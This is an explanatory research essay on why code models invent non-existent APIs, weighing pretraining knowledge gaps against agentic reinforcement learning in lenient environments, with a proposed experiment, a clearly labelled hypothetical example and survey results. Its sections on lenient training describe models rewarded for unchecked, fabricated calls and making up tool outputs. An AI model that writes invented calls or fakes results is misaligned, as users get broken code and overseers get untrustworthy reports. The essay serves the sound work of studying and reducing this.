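# Do invented APIs come from pretraining or from agentic reinforcement learning?

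## What an invented API is, and where in training it could arise

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of names through which one piece of software uses another. It covers the packages a programmer can install, the functions inside them, the web addresses at which a service takes requests, and the parameters for each. Language models that write code sometimes use API names that do not exist. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from tests on the Python libraries for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt for CodeGemma-7B, a small coding model Google released that year, contained a few lines that set up a client for Azure Service Fabric, Microsoft's system for running applications across many machines. These were followed by a comment with the instruction to get the latest upgrade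 details of a "compose deployment". The model then called `get_latest_upgrade_details`, a method that does not exist in the library. The real method is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

The model made a plausible guess by joining the comment's opening words, "Get latest upgrade details", with underscores, as a Python programmer would. A reader who does not know the library would see nothing wrong with the line, and Python raises no error until the line runs.

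An invented API is a package, function, endpoint or parameter that a model uses but that does not exist in the relevant registry, library or service. Researchers have not settled why models invent them. One explanation is that the model read too little about rare or recent APIs during pretraining. Another is that during agentic reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises with tools, it may have earned rewards for calls that a real service would reject. Published invention rates measure different things, so they help answer the question only when it is clear what each one measures.

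### Four kinds of invention

Packages are the easiest to check because public registries list them, including PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who asks for Python code to store a password safely and gets a program that imports `securehashlib`, a package nobody has published. A lookup in today's registry would miss some inventions, since anyone, including an attacker spreading malware, can register a name after a model has begun to invent it. Krishna and colleagues therefore also count as invented any package that first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its pretraining data contains little or nothing. A guessed JavaScript name is also more likely than a guessed Rust name to match a real package by chance, because npm held about 3.4 million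 names when they compared the registries and crates.io held about 170,000.

A registry can't verify a function or method, so the checker needs the library's own definitions. Jain and colleagues build a stub, an empty function with the same name and parameters as the real one, and try to bind the model's call to it. Binding succeeds only if the method exists, all required arguments are present and there are no unknown arguments. This check doesn't require running anything in the cloud. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) uses a table of every class, method and constant in the official Android specification. It adds inherited methods to each class so that the checker doesn't flag legitimate calls to them as invented.

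The same stub catches invented parameters. In another of Jain and colleagues' examples, CodeGemma-7B called a real and common Amazon method, `complete_lifecycle_action`, but passed it `LifecycleHookToken` instead of the actual parameter, `LifecycleActionToken`. Checking against the signature can also flag a parameter that works, because some Python functions accept keyword arguments that their signatures do not list.

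Web endpoints have no function signature. In *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025) define an endpoint as a URL together with an HTTP method such as GET or POST. They set models 395 tasks on four services (Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack). They ran the generated code, intercepted each request before it left the machine, and compared it with the service's published OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable list of endpoints and parameters. The comparison distinguishes requests that are valid but wrong for the task from requests the specification does not allow. Among the open-weight models whose code ran, 14% to 39% of URLs were not in the specification.

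Most studies measure one of these kinds, and the choice matters a good deal. In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write unit tests for real projects in five programming languages, then sorted the failures they classed as API hallucination by type. In PHP, 89% of those failures were imports of non-existent packages. In Go, 23% were such imports and 71% were non-existent functions in real packages. A registry lookup would therefore have caught most of these failures in PHP but missed most of them in Go.

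### Errors that resemble inventions

Some failed calls misuse a real API rather than invent one. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) proposes asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it refers to. If not, the code contains an invention, such as an import of a module that does not exist. An off-by-one bound in a sorting routine is an ordinary bug, because the algorithm is real. Published categories often don't make this distinction. The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) has a class called "API knowledge conflict" that groups a forgotten import of a real library with extra or incorrect parameters. In Jain and colleagues' more careful breakdown, only 53% of GPT-4o's failures on rarely used APIs were calls to something that does not exist. Another 34% misused the right method, and 13% called a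 real method that did a different job.

A deprecated API still exists, though its maintainers advise against using it, and a removed one existed in an earlier release. A model that reproduces either has remembered something out of date rather than invented a name. Le Quang and colleagues include deprecated calls in their total, though these make up about 1% of it or less. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) separates outdated names from invented ones more precisely. It tracked the public names in the widely used scientific libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 releases, so it could sort wrong answers into names that never existed in any of those releases, names that exist only in another release, and real names that were the wrong choice. For models up to GPT-5.5, the last kind of error was the most common, so a low score on popular libraries is weak evidence of invention.

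In Python, the module name in an import line can differ from the package's registered name. For example, the package `opencv-python` provides the module `cv2`, and PyYAML provides `yaml`. A checker that looks up import names in PyPI without a table of such pairs can count correct code as invented or match the module to an unrelated package.

An unavailable tool call is a call to a tool that the harness does not offer in that session, whether or not the tool exists elsewhere. The harness is the software around a model that defines its tools, runs its calls and returns the results. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests for such calls by asking a model for the current time while giving it no tools. Some models call a function such as `get_current_time` anyway and make up its output. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) separates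 three cases that a single rate would combine: a tool that appears in no registry, a real tool called with an argument it does not declare, and a real tool that was called correctly but was off limits at that step. The last case involves no false belief about which tools or arguments exist.

The invented name can also come from the user's request. Dasu and colleagues asked 17 models how to use `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that does not exist, and 16 treated it as real. Krishna and colleagues call such cases induced, and call a case natural when the model comes up with the name itself. They found induced cases nearly twice as frequent. Induced rates measure how readily a model accepts a false premise, so they should not be read as rates of spontaneous invention.

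### What a wrong name leads to at each stage of training

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training sequence for a coding model as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Models meant to work as agents commonly go through agentic reinforcement learning as well.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text and code from the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model doesn't run any calls or receive any tool output at this stage. Training corrects a wrong name only where the data contains the right one. For example, if a file contains `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress` and the model favoured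 some other continuation, the update moves probability towards the real name. This correction happens thousands of times for a method that appears in thousands of files. For a method that appears in only three, or that came out after the data collection ended, the model relies mostly on naming habits learned from other libraries, which produce names like the one CodeGemma-7B wrote. The result of pretraining is called the base model.

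Supervised fine-tuning applies the same penalty to a smaller set of examples, training the model to imitate good answers to requests. Gao and colleagues point out that this gives no explicit signal about which tokens the model must not produce, and that it can reinforce incorrect tokens that recur in the examples. An invented function in an example would pass for correct code unless somebody had run it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does include negative feedback, because people's preferences between answers can lower the probability of a bad one. However, an invented name counts against an answer only if the person judging it notices.

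Agentic reinforcement learning differs in that something responds to the call. The model writes a call, the harness passes it to a tool, the reply enters the model's context, and the model takes its next step. At the end a grader scores the outcome, for instance by running tests. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and an attempt with reward *r* receives the advantage

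*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its *A* is positive and less likely if its *A* is negative. In the basic version, every token in an attempt has the same *A*, regardless of whether individual calls were good or bad.

In agentic reinforcement learning, a model that calls an invented API can get an error message and perhaps fail the task, which never happens in pretraining. This correction occurs only if the training environment (the tools, the services and the grader) provides it. A strict environment rejects the calls that the real service would reject. A lenient one responds to an invalid call as if it had worked, as a simulator may do, or rewards an attempt that contains one. Training in a lenient environment then makes the invented name more likely, along with the other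 tokens in the attempt.

### The two explanations

According to the knowledge-gap explanation, a model invents an API because pretraining left it with a weak memory of the real one, so a plausible name is the most probable continuation. The best support for this explanation is that models invent APIs without any reinforcement learning. For example, in Jain and colleagues' test, the open base model StarCoder2-15B called something non-existent in 56% of its failures on rarely used APIs. But a weak memory does not explain why an agent guesses when it could search the documentation or say that it is unsure.

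The lenient-environment explanation is mainly about that choice. On this account, reinforcement learning shapes what a model does when it reaches one of the gaps that every model has. If plausible calls earned as much reward as checked ones, training gave the model no reason to check, and the habit might extend to APIs it knows fairly well. Yin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They saved checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) during GRPO training on tool-use tasks and found that hallucinated tool use rose along with the reward. But their test concerns unavailable tools, not invented APIs. Hallucinated tool use also rose when they trained on school mathematics problems with no tools involved, which leniency in a tool environment cannot explain.

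Both explanations could be true of the same model. The disagreement is over how much less often a current coding agent would invent APIs if its developers changed only its training environment, and how much less often if they changed only what the model knows.

The cause of invented APIs determines where developers should put their effort. If the cause is a knowledge gap, newer training data or documentation in the prompt should help. Jain and colleagues raised StarCoder2-3B from 42% valid calls to 87% by adding the right method's description and argument list to the prompt. Poor retrieval can do harm, though. GPT-4o's valid calls on common APIs fell from 94% to 55% when the search returned the right page only half the time. If the cause is a habit of guessing, making documentation available will help less, because the model has to open it. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent looks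 something up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. The solution would then be a stricter training environment, in which invented calls fail as they would in use.

A fix can work without revealing the cause of the error. Even a model that guesses out of habit can copy the right name from its prompt, so a gain from documentation is only weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. A gain from constrained decoding is even weaker evidence about the cause, because the technique blocks any token that the specification does not allow, whichever stage of training led the model to produce it. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) used it to eliminate illegal URLs, methods and arguments in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*.

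## What experiment would separate the two causes

Attributing invented APIs to a stage of training means claiming that the invention rate would have changed by some amount if developers had altered that stage and kept the rest of the training fixed. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) formalize this by defining a stage's effect as the final model's performance on an input minus the performance of a model trained without that stage's updates but with all the others. Retraining a model without the stage takes a lot of compute, so they estimate its performance from the recorded updates with a first-order approximation, which they tested on image classification and toxic text detection.

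The experiment should change each stage rather than remove it. A model without pretraining cannot write code, so removing pretraining would show only that every invention, and every correct call, depends on it. A developer wants to know the effect of changing a stage, such as adding copies of an API's documentation to the pretraining data, or training in a strict environment that rejects invalid calls instead of a lenient one that accepts them. *Y*(*f*, *e*) is the invention rate on APIs that appear *f* times in pretraining, for a model then trained in environment *e*. The effect of leniency on those APIs is *Y*(*f*, lenient) − *Y*(*f*, strict). The effect of rarity in a given environment is *Y*(rare, *e*) − *Y*(common, *e*).

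### Why the model guesses, and why it guesses this name

An invented call needs two explanations: why the model wrote it from memory instead of checking or declining, and why the name was wrong. Let *g* be the share of prompts on which the model writes a call without checking, and *w* the share of those unchecked calls that are inventions. If checked calls are always valid, then

invention rate = *g* × *w*.

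Training can change *g* and *w* separately. More copies of an API in the pretraining data should lower *w*, and a strict environment should lower *g*.

Some tests isolate one of the two quantities. Dasu and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate in their study, how to use `@secure-io/sanitize`, an npm package that does not exist. In an induced case like this, the prompt supplies the name, so only the model's willingness to go along with it needs explaining. But the model also invented details of its own, crediting the package to Microsoft and documenting an options object for it.

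Confident guessing can begin in pretraining, so *w* and *g* can't be neatly assigned to pretraining and reinforcement learning respectively. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, without reinforcement learning. As soon as the models learned facts about particular people in the data, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in it. An experiment therefore needs an arm without reinforcement learning to show how much confident guessing was already present after pretraining.

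### A worked example

The rates below are made up to show the arithmetic. No study has measured them.

| Model | Common APIs | Rare APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 40% |
| After training in a lenient environment | 8% | 60% |
| After training in a strict environment | 4% | 25% |

Comparing the lenient-trained model with its starting checkpoint shows that reinforcement learning raised the rate of invention on rare APIs by 20 points, from 40% to 60%. This comparison underestimates the effect of leniency, because the same amount of training in a strict environment would have lowered the rate to 25%. Leniency therefore accounts for 60 − 25 = 35 points, which is the 20-point rise plus the 15-point drop that strict training would have produced. A before-and-after comparison can even miss the effect completely. If lenient training had left the rate at 40%, the comparison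 would have shown no change, although leniency would still have accounted for 15 points.

This 35-point gap could come entirely from how often each model guesses. Suppose that on 100 prompts about rare APIs, the lenient-trained model writes an unchecked call 96 times and the strict-trained model does so 40 times. Then 60 of the 96 unchecked calls and 25 of the 40 are inventions, a rate of 62.5% for both models. Both would recall rare APIs equally poorly, and the training environment would have changed only how often they wrote a call from memory without checking it.

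On common APIs, leniency adds only 8 − 4 = 4 points. The interaction between leniency and frequency is the difference between leniency's effects on rare and common APIs, 35 − 4 = 31 points. Equivalently, rarity adds 52 points after lenient training and 21 after strict training, a difference of 31. But the size of an interaction depends on the scale. As a ratio, leniency has nearly the same effect on both groups, multiplying the invention rate by 2.4 on rare APIs and by 2 on common ones. This is roughly what *g* × *w* implies if leniency raises *g* by a similar factor everywhere. A study that reports only "an interaction" omits the four rates, which readers need to compare the effects on both scales.

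The shares of inventions attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%, because some inventions depend on both causes. In the example, the rate on rare APIs is 60%. Making the environment strict could remove 35 of those 60 points (58%), and making the rare APIs as familiar as the common ones could remove 52 (87%). The shares sum to 145% because both include the same 31 points. Those inventions need both a gap in memory and a habit of guessing, so removing either one prevents them.

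*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this problem with hypothetical cancer rates per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 of 12 (67%). These shares add up to more than 100%, and Rothman and Greenland point out that such sums have no upper limit. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* presents a method that forces the total to exactly 100%, but it gives weights to classes of causal mechanism, and one mechanism can include several causes. A similar accounting of the 60 points would attribute 4 to leniency alone, 21 to rarity alone, 31 to the two together and 4 to neither. No further data would divide the 31 joint points,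 which make up more than half of the total.

The overall effect also depends on the mix of APIs. If 90% of calls from a developer's users go to common APIs, leniency adds 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 35 = 7.1 points to the overall rate. With an even mix, it adds 19.5 points. Two studies with identical results in every cell of the table could therefore report very different figures for "the effect of the training environment".

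### Planting libraries in the pretraining data

To fill in such a table with real measurements, researchers would have to control how often a model saw each API. The clean way to do this is to write fictional libraries and randomly choose how many copies of each go into the pretraining data. Models invent less often when they use common APIs, but popular libraries also differ from obscure ones in age, documentation and how regular their names are, so observed frequency is a weak substitute.

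Each library would need documentation, tutorials, example programs and a working implementation, so that researchers can check every call by running it. Some methods should have names that a programmer would guess from the description, and others should break the pattern. A model could get the regular names right by guessing, but it must have learned the irregular ones to get them right.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent for the planting. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a large English corpus, and for most kinds of text they randomly assigned each item to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They had first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the planted text, to keep the counts accurate. They trained their main models at every combination of two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two corpus sizes (100 and 500 billion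 tokens), with and without the insertions. The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not harm the models' general performance.

Two of their results affect how an experimenter should plant libraries. First, the model memorized the same number of copies less strongly in a larger corpus, so copy counts are hard to interpret without the corpus size. Second, the final model had forgotten text inserted only during the first quarter of training, while text inserted only during the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run. The experimenter should therefore spread libraries evenly through training, so that an effect of position isn't mistaken for an effect of frequency.

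The form of the copies also matters. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of the open model OLMo and inserted passages about fictional entities once, ten times word for word, or ten times in paraphrase. Each exposure immediately raised the probability of the fact, but the gain then decayed. Identical copies produced a larger gain than paraphrases, but it decayed faster, so the two ended at a similar level. In *FictionalQA* (2025), which used documents about fictional events, training on structured lists of facts improved question answering least, and training on more varied documents improved it more. A fictional library that exists only as a reference list would probably be harder to learn than the number of copies suggests.

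*Physics of Language Models* (2023) used this method with biographies of 100,000 invented people, and a later part of the series (2024) compared models that saw each fact 100 or 1,000 times. Cost has been the main obstacle to doing the same in realistic pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reduced it by running ten unrelated experiments inside a single training run of 210 billion tokens. Together the experiments altered 1.8% of the data, and the paper found negligible interaction between them. In one of the ten, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to some fictional facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often they would appear next. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. An experiment on invented APIs could share a run in the same way, and could aim for chosen levels of knowledge as well as chosen numbers of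 copies.

Fine-tuning a finished model on new libraries takes even less compute, and several groups have done it. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) generates coding exercises from a private library's specifications and fine-tunes on them. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), Liu, Lu and colleagues trained released models on eight Python libraries, one at a time. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points where the model started below 28%, but by only 2.7 points on the one library where it started at 31.1%, even though the training loss fell normally there too. An experimenter should therefore test what a model has learned about each new library instead of inferring it from the loss.

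Fine-tuning is a poor imitation of rarity in pretraining, though. It puts the exposures close together at the end of training, and Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new individuals quickly corrupts what a model had stored about earlier ones. The number of exposures needed also seems to differ. *Believe It or Not* (2025) typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents to make a model's answers agree with a false fact. The comparison is imperfect because a false fact has to displace a true one, while a fictional library does not.

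Fewer studies have followed planted material into reinforcement learning. *Apertus* (2025), an open model, has 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon in its pretraining data and none in its later training data, so researchers can test whether the falsehoods survive ordinary post-training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to study when reinforcement learning builds new skills and when it only amplifies old ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) came closest to the full design in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic problems, varied how much of the data used a rare story setting, and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to the rare setting, even on the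 hardest problems, when 1% of the pretraining data used it, but not when 0% or 0.1% did.

If APIs behave similarly, the effect of an environment will vary with how frequent the API is, and an experiment that compares only "rare" and "common" APIs could miss the turning point. In a separate experiment, the same researchers compared a reward for the right answer with a stricter one that also required every step to be correct, and the stricter reward raised accuracy. They did not test the stricter reward at different levels of exposure, which an experiment on invented APIs would have to do.

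### Strict and lenient arms from one base model

The researchers would start with a single base model, use a short stage of supervised fine-tuning to teach it the format of tool calls, and make three copies of the resulting checkpoint. One copy would get no reinforcement learning. The other two would train on the same tasks with the same tools, documentation, reward rule and number of attempts. The only difference would be that one environment returns an error for an invalid call, while the other returns a plausible success.

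The reward must be based on the outcome that the environment reported. Otherwise, a model in the lenient arm could receive a false success message and still lose the reward when a real test failed. A larger experiment could use that setup as a fourth arm, to separate the effect of the message from that of the reward.

*MLToolBench* (2026) shows that researchers can match experimental arms this closely. Its agents learned to do machine-learning development with diagnostic tools, in three reinforcement learning conditions that shared the same starting checkpoint, data, interface, budget, settings and pass-or-fail reward. One condition shuffled the tools' scores, so the feedback no longer corresponded to what the agent had done. Success was 10 points higher on familiar tasks and 3 points higher on unfamiliar ones when the scores were not shuffled, so the tools' replies alone can alter what a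 model learns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested the opposite of leniency by making tools fail at random during training. A 10% failure rate slowed learning in a 3-billion-parameter model but hardly changed its final success in an environment without these failures. However, random errors don't depend on whether a name was right, so this result doesn't predict how false successes would affect learning.

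Existing systems supply most of the parts for this experiment. For the strict arm, the simulator in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) is instructed to check that a tool exists and to return an error if it does not. That system also gives invalid calls a reward of −1. The experiment would have to leave this penalty out, because it changes more than the simulator's reply. *Agent World Model* (2026) also checks at every step that the agent has called only tools on the server's list. For the lenient arm, a simulator could use the kind of format check in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), which looks for the right tags and valid JSON, and then write a reply whether or not the method exists.

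Training only in a strict environment would not separate the two causes. In *ToolRLA* (2026), calls to unknown tools fell from about 8% to under 1% after GRPO training. But the system also listed every valid tool in the prompt, repeated that list in its error messages, and had fine-tuned the model on examples of recovering from a wrong name. The fall is the combined effect of these measures and the training, and there was no lenient arm for comparison. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well tool-using agents cope with disturbances, leaves to a future version the disturbances that would make up the lenient arm: calls to non-existent tools, false success messages and fabricated data.

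All three arms would then take the same strict test. Half of the fictional libraries at each count should be held out of reinforcement learning. If lenient training makes the model invent more APIs only for the libraries it practised with, it has taught particular wrong names. If the model also invents more for the held-out libraries, the training has taught a general habit. The test should include real services that neither environment imitated, because a habit that appears only with fictional libraries would matter little to people who use coding agents.

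### What each explanation predicts

| Measurement on held-out libraries | Knowledge gap alone | Lenient environment as a major cause |
|---|---|---|
| Invention as copies rise, without reinforcement learning | Falls steeply | Also falls |
| Lenient arm compared with no reinforcement learning, rare libraries | About the same | Higher |
| Lenient arm compared with strict arm, familiar libraries | Both near zero | Higher if the habit is strong |
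| How often the model opens available documentation | Depends on copies | Much less after lenient training |
| Correct names when it must answer from memory | Depends on copies | Depends on copies |

A steep fall in invention as the number of copies rises would fit both explanations, because models remember frequent names better whichever is true. Comparing the training environments is more informative, but a difference between the lenient and strict arms would not settle the question by itself. Strict training might teach a model to look things up, which would reduce inventions caused by gaps in memory. If the lenient arm ended level with the arm that had no reinforcement learning, then lenient training would have taught nothing, and strict training would simply be a good remedy. If training rewarded a habit of guessing, the lenient arm should invent more APIs after training than before.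 In the worked example, its invention rate on rare APIs rises by 20 points.

A result could also count against both explanations. If both trained arms invented more APIs than the starting checkpoint did, and by the same amount, then something about reinforcement learning other than the replies to invalid calls would have caused the increase.

### How many prompts and training runs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two invention rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly

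*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent prompts, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For the made-up rates on rare APIs, 60% and 25%, that is only 28. For 8% and 4% on common APIs it is about 550. Detecting the 31-point interaction takes about 45 prompts in each of the four cells.

Such experiments need many prompts because the rates of invention are low. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) tested six models on realistic Python tasks and found a rate of invented packages near zero across 1,134 generated programs. It then added prompts that name suspicious packages, but these induce inventions that might not occur naturally. Telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate would take about 4,700 prompts per arm. Functions and parameters of unfamiliar libraries make better test items than packages for everyday tasks.

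Prompts about the same library are not independent either, since a model that never learned the library will get most of them wrong. With 20 prompts per library and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the required number of prompts grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, from 550 to about 2,640, spread over 132 libraries. Using the same libraries in both arms offsets part of this increase.

More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. Two runs in the same environment will end with different invention rates because of random variation, and an experiment with one run per arm can't separate this variation from the effect of leniency. Five runs per arm can reliably detect a difference of about twice the standard deviation between runs. If that deviation were 4 points, the experiment would easily detect the 35-point effect on rare APIs but would probably miss the 4-point effect on common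 ones. The design would take one pretraining run and ten reinforcement learning runs. That looks feasible at the sizes that Wei and colleagues trained, but they also found that larger models memorise text from fewer copies, so the exact counts would not carry over to the largest commercial models.

### Confounds

Prompt format is likely to be the first problem with the comparison. A base model continues text, whereas a trained agent answers requests, so a clumsy prompt could make the base model look more ignorant than it is. For example, after training on 16 copies of a planted biography, Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model could pick out the person's missing details with almost perfect accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did far worse when it contained only the name. Using the same supervised fine-tuning stage for all three arms removes most of this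 problem. Testing the models on plain code completion as well as the agent task would check for any remaining effect.

The length of the model's reasoning is harder to control. Yin and colleagues trained two versions of one model with the same data, reward and settings, but required only one to reason before it called a tool. On their no-tool test, the model hallucinated in 34.8% of cases before training, 41.4% after training without reasoning and 90.2% after training with it. The test measured calls to unavailable tools, not invented APIs, but a difference that large could hide an effect of leniency. Strict error messages might well make a model reason for longer, because it has failures to think about. Comparing only answers with equally long reasoning afterwards would not fix this, since the length may be part of how the environment has its effect. It is better to give both arms the same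 reasoning limit during training and to run the test with reasoning switched on and off.

Strict training could lower the invention rate just by making the model refuse more requests, which would also make it less useful. Researchers should therefore classify every answer as a valid call, an invented call, a lookup or a refusal, and publish the share of each. These shares also give *g* and *w* directly.

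Both arms also need equal access to documentation, which takes more than giving them the same search tool. An error message that lists the valid names is itself documentation, and only the strict arm would see it. The wording of errors can matter for other reasons too. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 20.4% on a tool-use benchmark when trained with specific error feedback, compared with 17.8% when trained with generic messages. The strict arm should therefore return only a statement that the method does not exist. The final test should run once with documentation and once without it. If the lenient-trained and strict-trained models invent names equally often without documentation but the strict-trained one invents fewer with it, the environment has changed how often the model checks the documentation but not its memory of the names.

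## Invention rates and how common an API is

Models invent API calls far more often when a task needs a rare API than when it needs a common one. In 2024 tests on two cloud libraries, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote a valid call in 94% of tasks on common methods and 39% on rare ones. This pattern is consistent with either pretraining or reinforcement learning as the cause, but a theorem about text prediction gives a reason to expect it from pretraining alone.

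### Why a text predictor makes up names

Suppose a collection of code contains 100 calls to a storage library. `put_object` appears 40 times, `get_object` 30 times, `list_objects` 15 times, and 15 other methods once each. The chance that the next call a programmer writes uses a method missing from the collection is roughly the share of calls whose method appears only once, here 15%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It works because a call picked at random from the 100 has a 15% chance of using a method that appears nowhere in the other 99.

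A model trained to predict such code gets the lowest penalty if it reserves about 15% of its probability for methods it has never seen. It must spread that probability over particular names, and there are many plausible names for every real one. When the model generates code, it therefore writes an unseen name about 15% of the time, and the name is nearly always wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this argument into a theorem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer prompts and may say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

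error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, each a prompt with a response. The singleton rate *s* is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by *N*. Every prompt has at least *m* plausible wrong answers. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model gives answers it assigns a probability above 1/*m* and how often those answers occur in the distribution the training data came from. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because if the two frequencies differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss.

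Suppose the pretraining data contains 100 million requests, each followed by the API call that fulfils it, and 15 million of them appear only once. Then *s* is 0.15. With 1,000 plausible wrong names per request, the second term is 0.002, and the third is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.015. If *δ* is 0.02, the model gets at least 11% of requests wrong. The bound is useful only for large datasets, because with 10,000 examples the third term alone would be 0.9.

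The proof uses the model as a classifier that labels an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*m*. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of right and wrong answers. If a method never appeared in training, the model has no way to distinguish its real name from the alternatives. The classifier is then wrong about half the time, so the model is wrong almost every time it writes a name.

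The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that there is one way to write each answer, and that each correct answer is a random choice unrelated to the others. Birthdays fit these assumptions well, but API names fit them less well because programmers follow naming conventions. For example, the prompt for `send_dtmf_tones`, a rare Azure method in the 2024 tests, includes the comment "Send DTMF tones to the current call". A model could guess that name from the comment without having seen the method, so its error rate on APIs can be lower than the bound for random answers.

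The theorem also explains why a base model guesses instead of declining. A calibrated model leaves questions unanswered about as often as its training data does, and source code almost never has "I don't know the method" where a call should be. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to decline, but this makes it less calibrated.

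*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory by varying the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records the models generated rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The researchers also fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once.

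In a second experiment, Miao and Kearns left the share of one-off facts unchanged and repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning. In T5-Small, a small model from Google, false statements fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition made the model favour well-learned facts when it wrote freely. How much a model invents can therefore change without a matching change in what it knows, even with no reinforcement learning. But in two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to current coding models, late repetition increased false statements and early repetition reduced them.

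More training data would not necessarily solve the problem. Under Kalai and Vempala's weaker assumptions, their bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero once the corpus is large enough. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, closed this gap with a bound that does not weaken as the corpus grows, because it is based on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that only repeated API names from its training data would invent none, but it could not write a call to a function that a programmer had just defined.

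The theory explains less about moderately common APIs. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong if they tend to appear more than once in training. In principle, a model could memorize every name it had read and guess only the rest. If models invent names for APIs that appear dozens of times in their training data, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

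### The gradient in CloudAPIBench

Jain and colleagues measured how invention rates vary with how common an API is in 2024, using a benchmark called CloudAPIBench. It has 622 tasks on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud libraries. Each task gives a few lines of set-up and then a comment describing one call, like the Azure Service Fabric prompt that CodeGemma-7B got wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet wrote new comments from the official documentation, so the tested models could not have memorized the prompts.

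Jain and colleagues used The Stack v2, one of the largest public collections of source code, to estimate how often each API appears in pretraining data. They searched files that import the provider's library or have the provider's name in their path, and counted every definition or call of a function with the API's name. They classified APIs with 0 to 10 occurrences as rare, those with 11 to 100 as medium, and those with more than 100 as common. A model's call was valid if it bound to a stub of a method that would do the task.

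| Model | Valid calls, common APIs | Valid calls, medium APIs | Valid calls, rare APIs | Calls to non-existent methods, rare APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 33% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% | 42% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% | 35% |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 88.78% | 52.00% | 13.48% | no breakdown |
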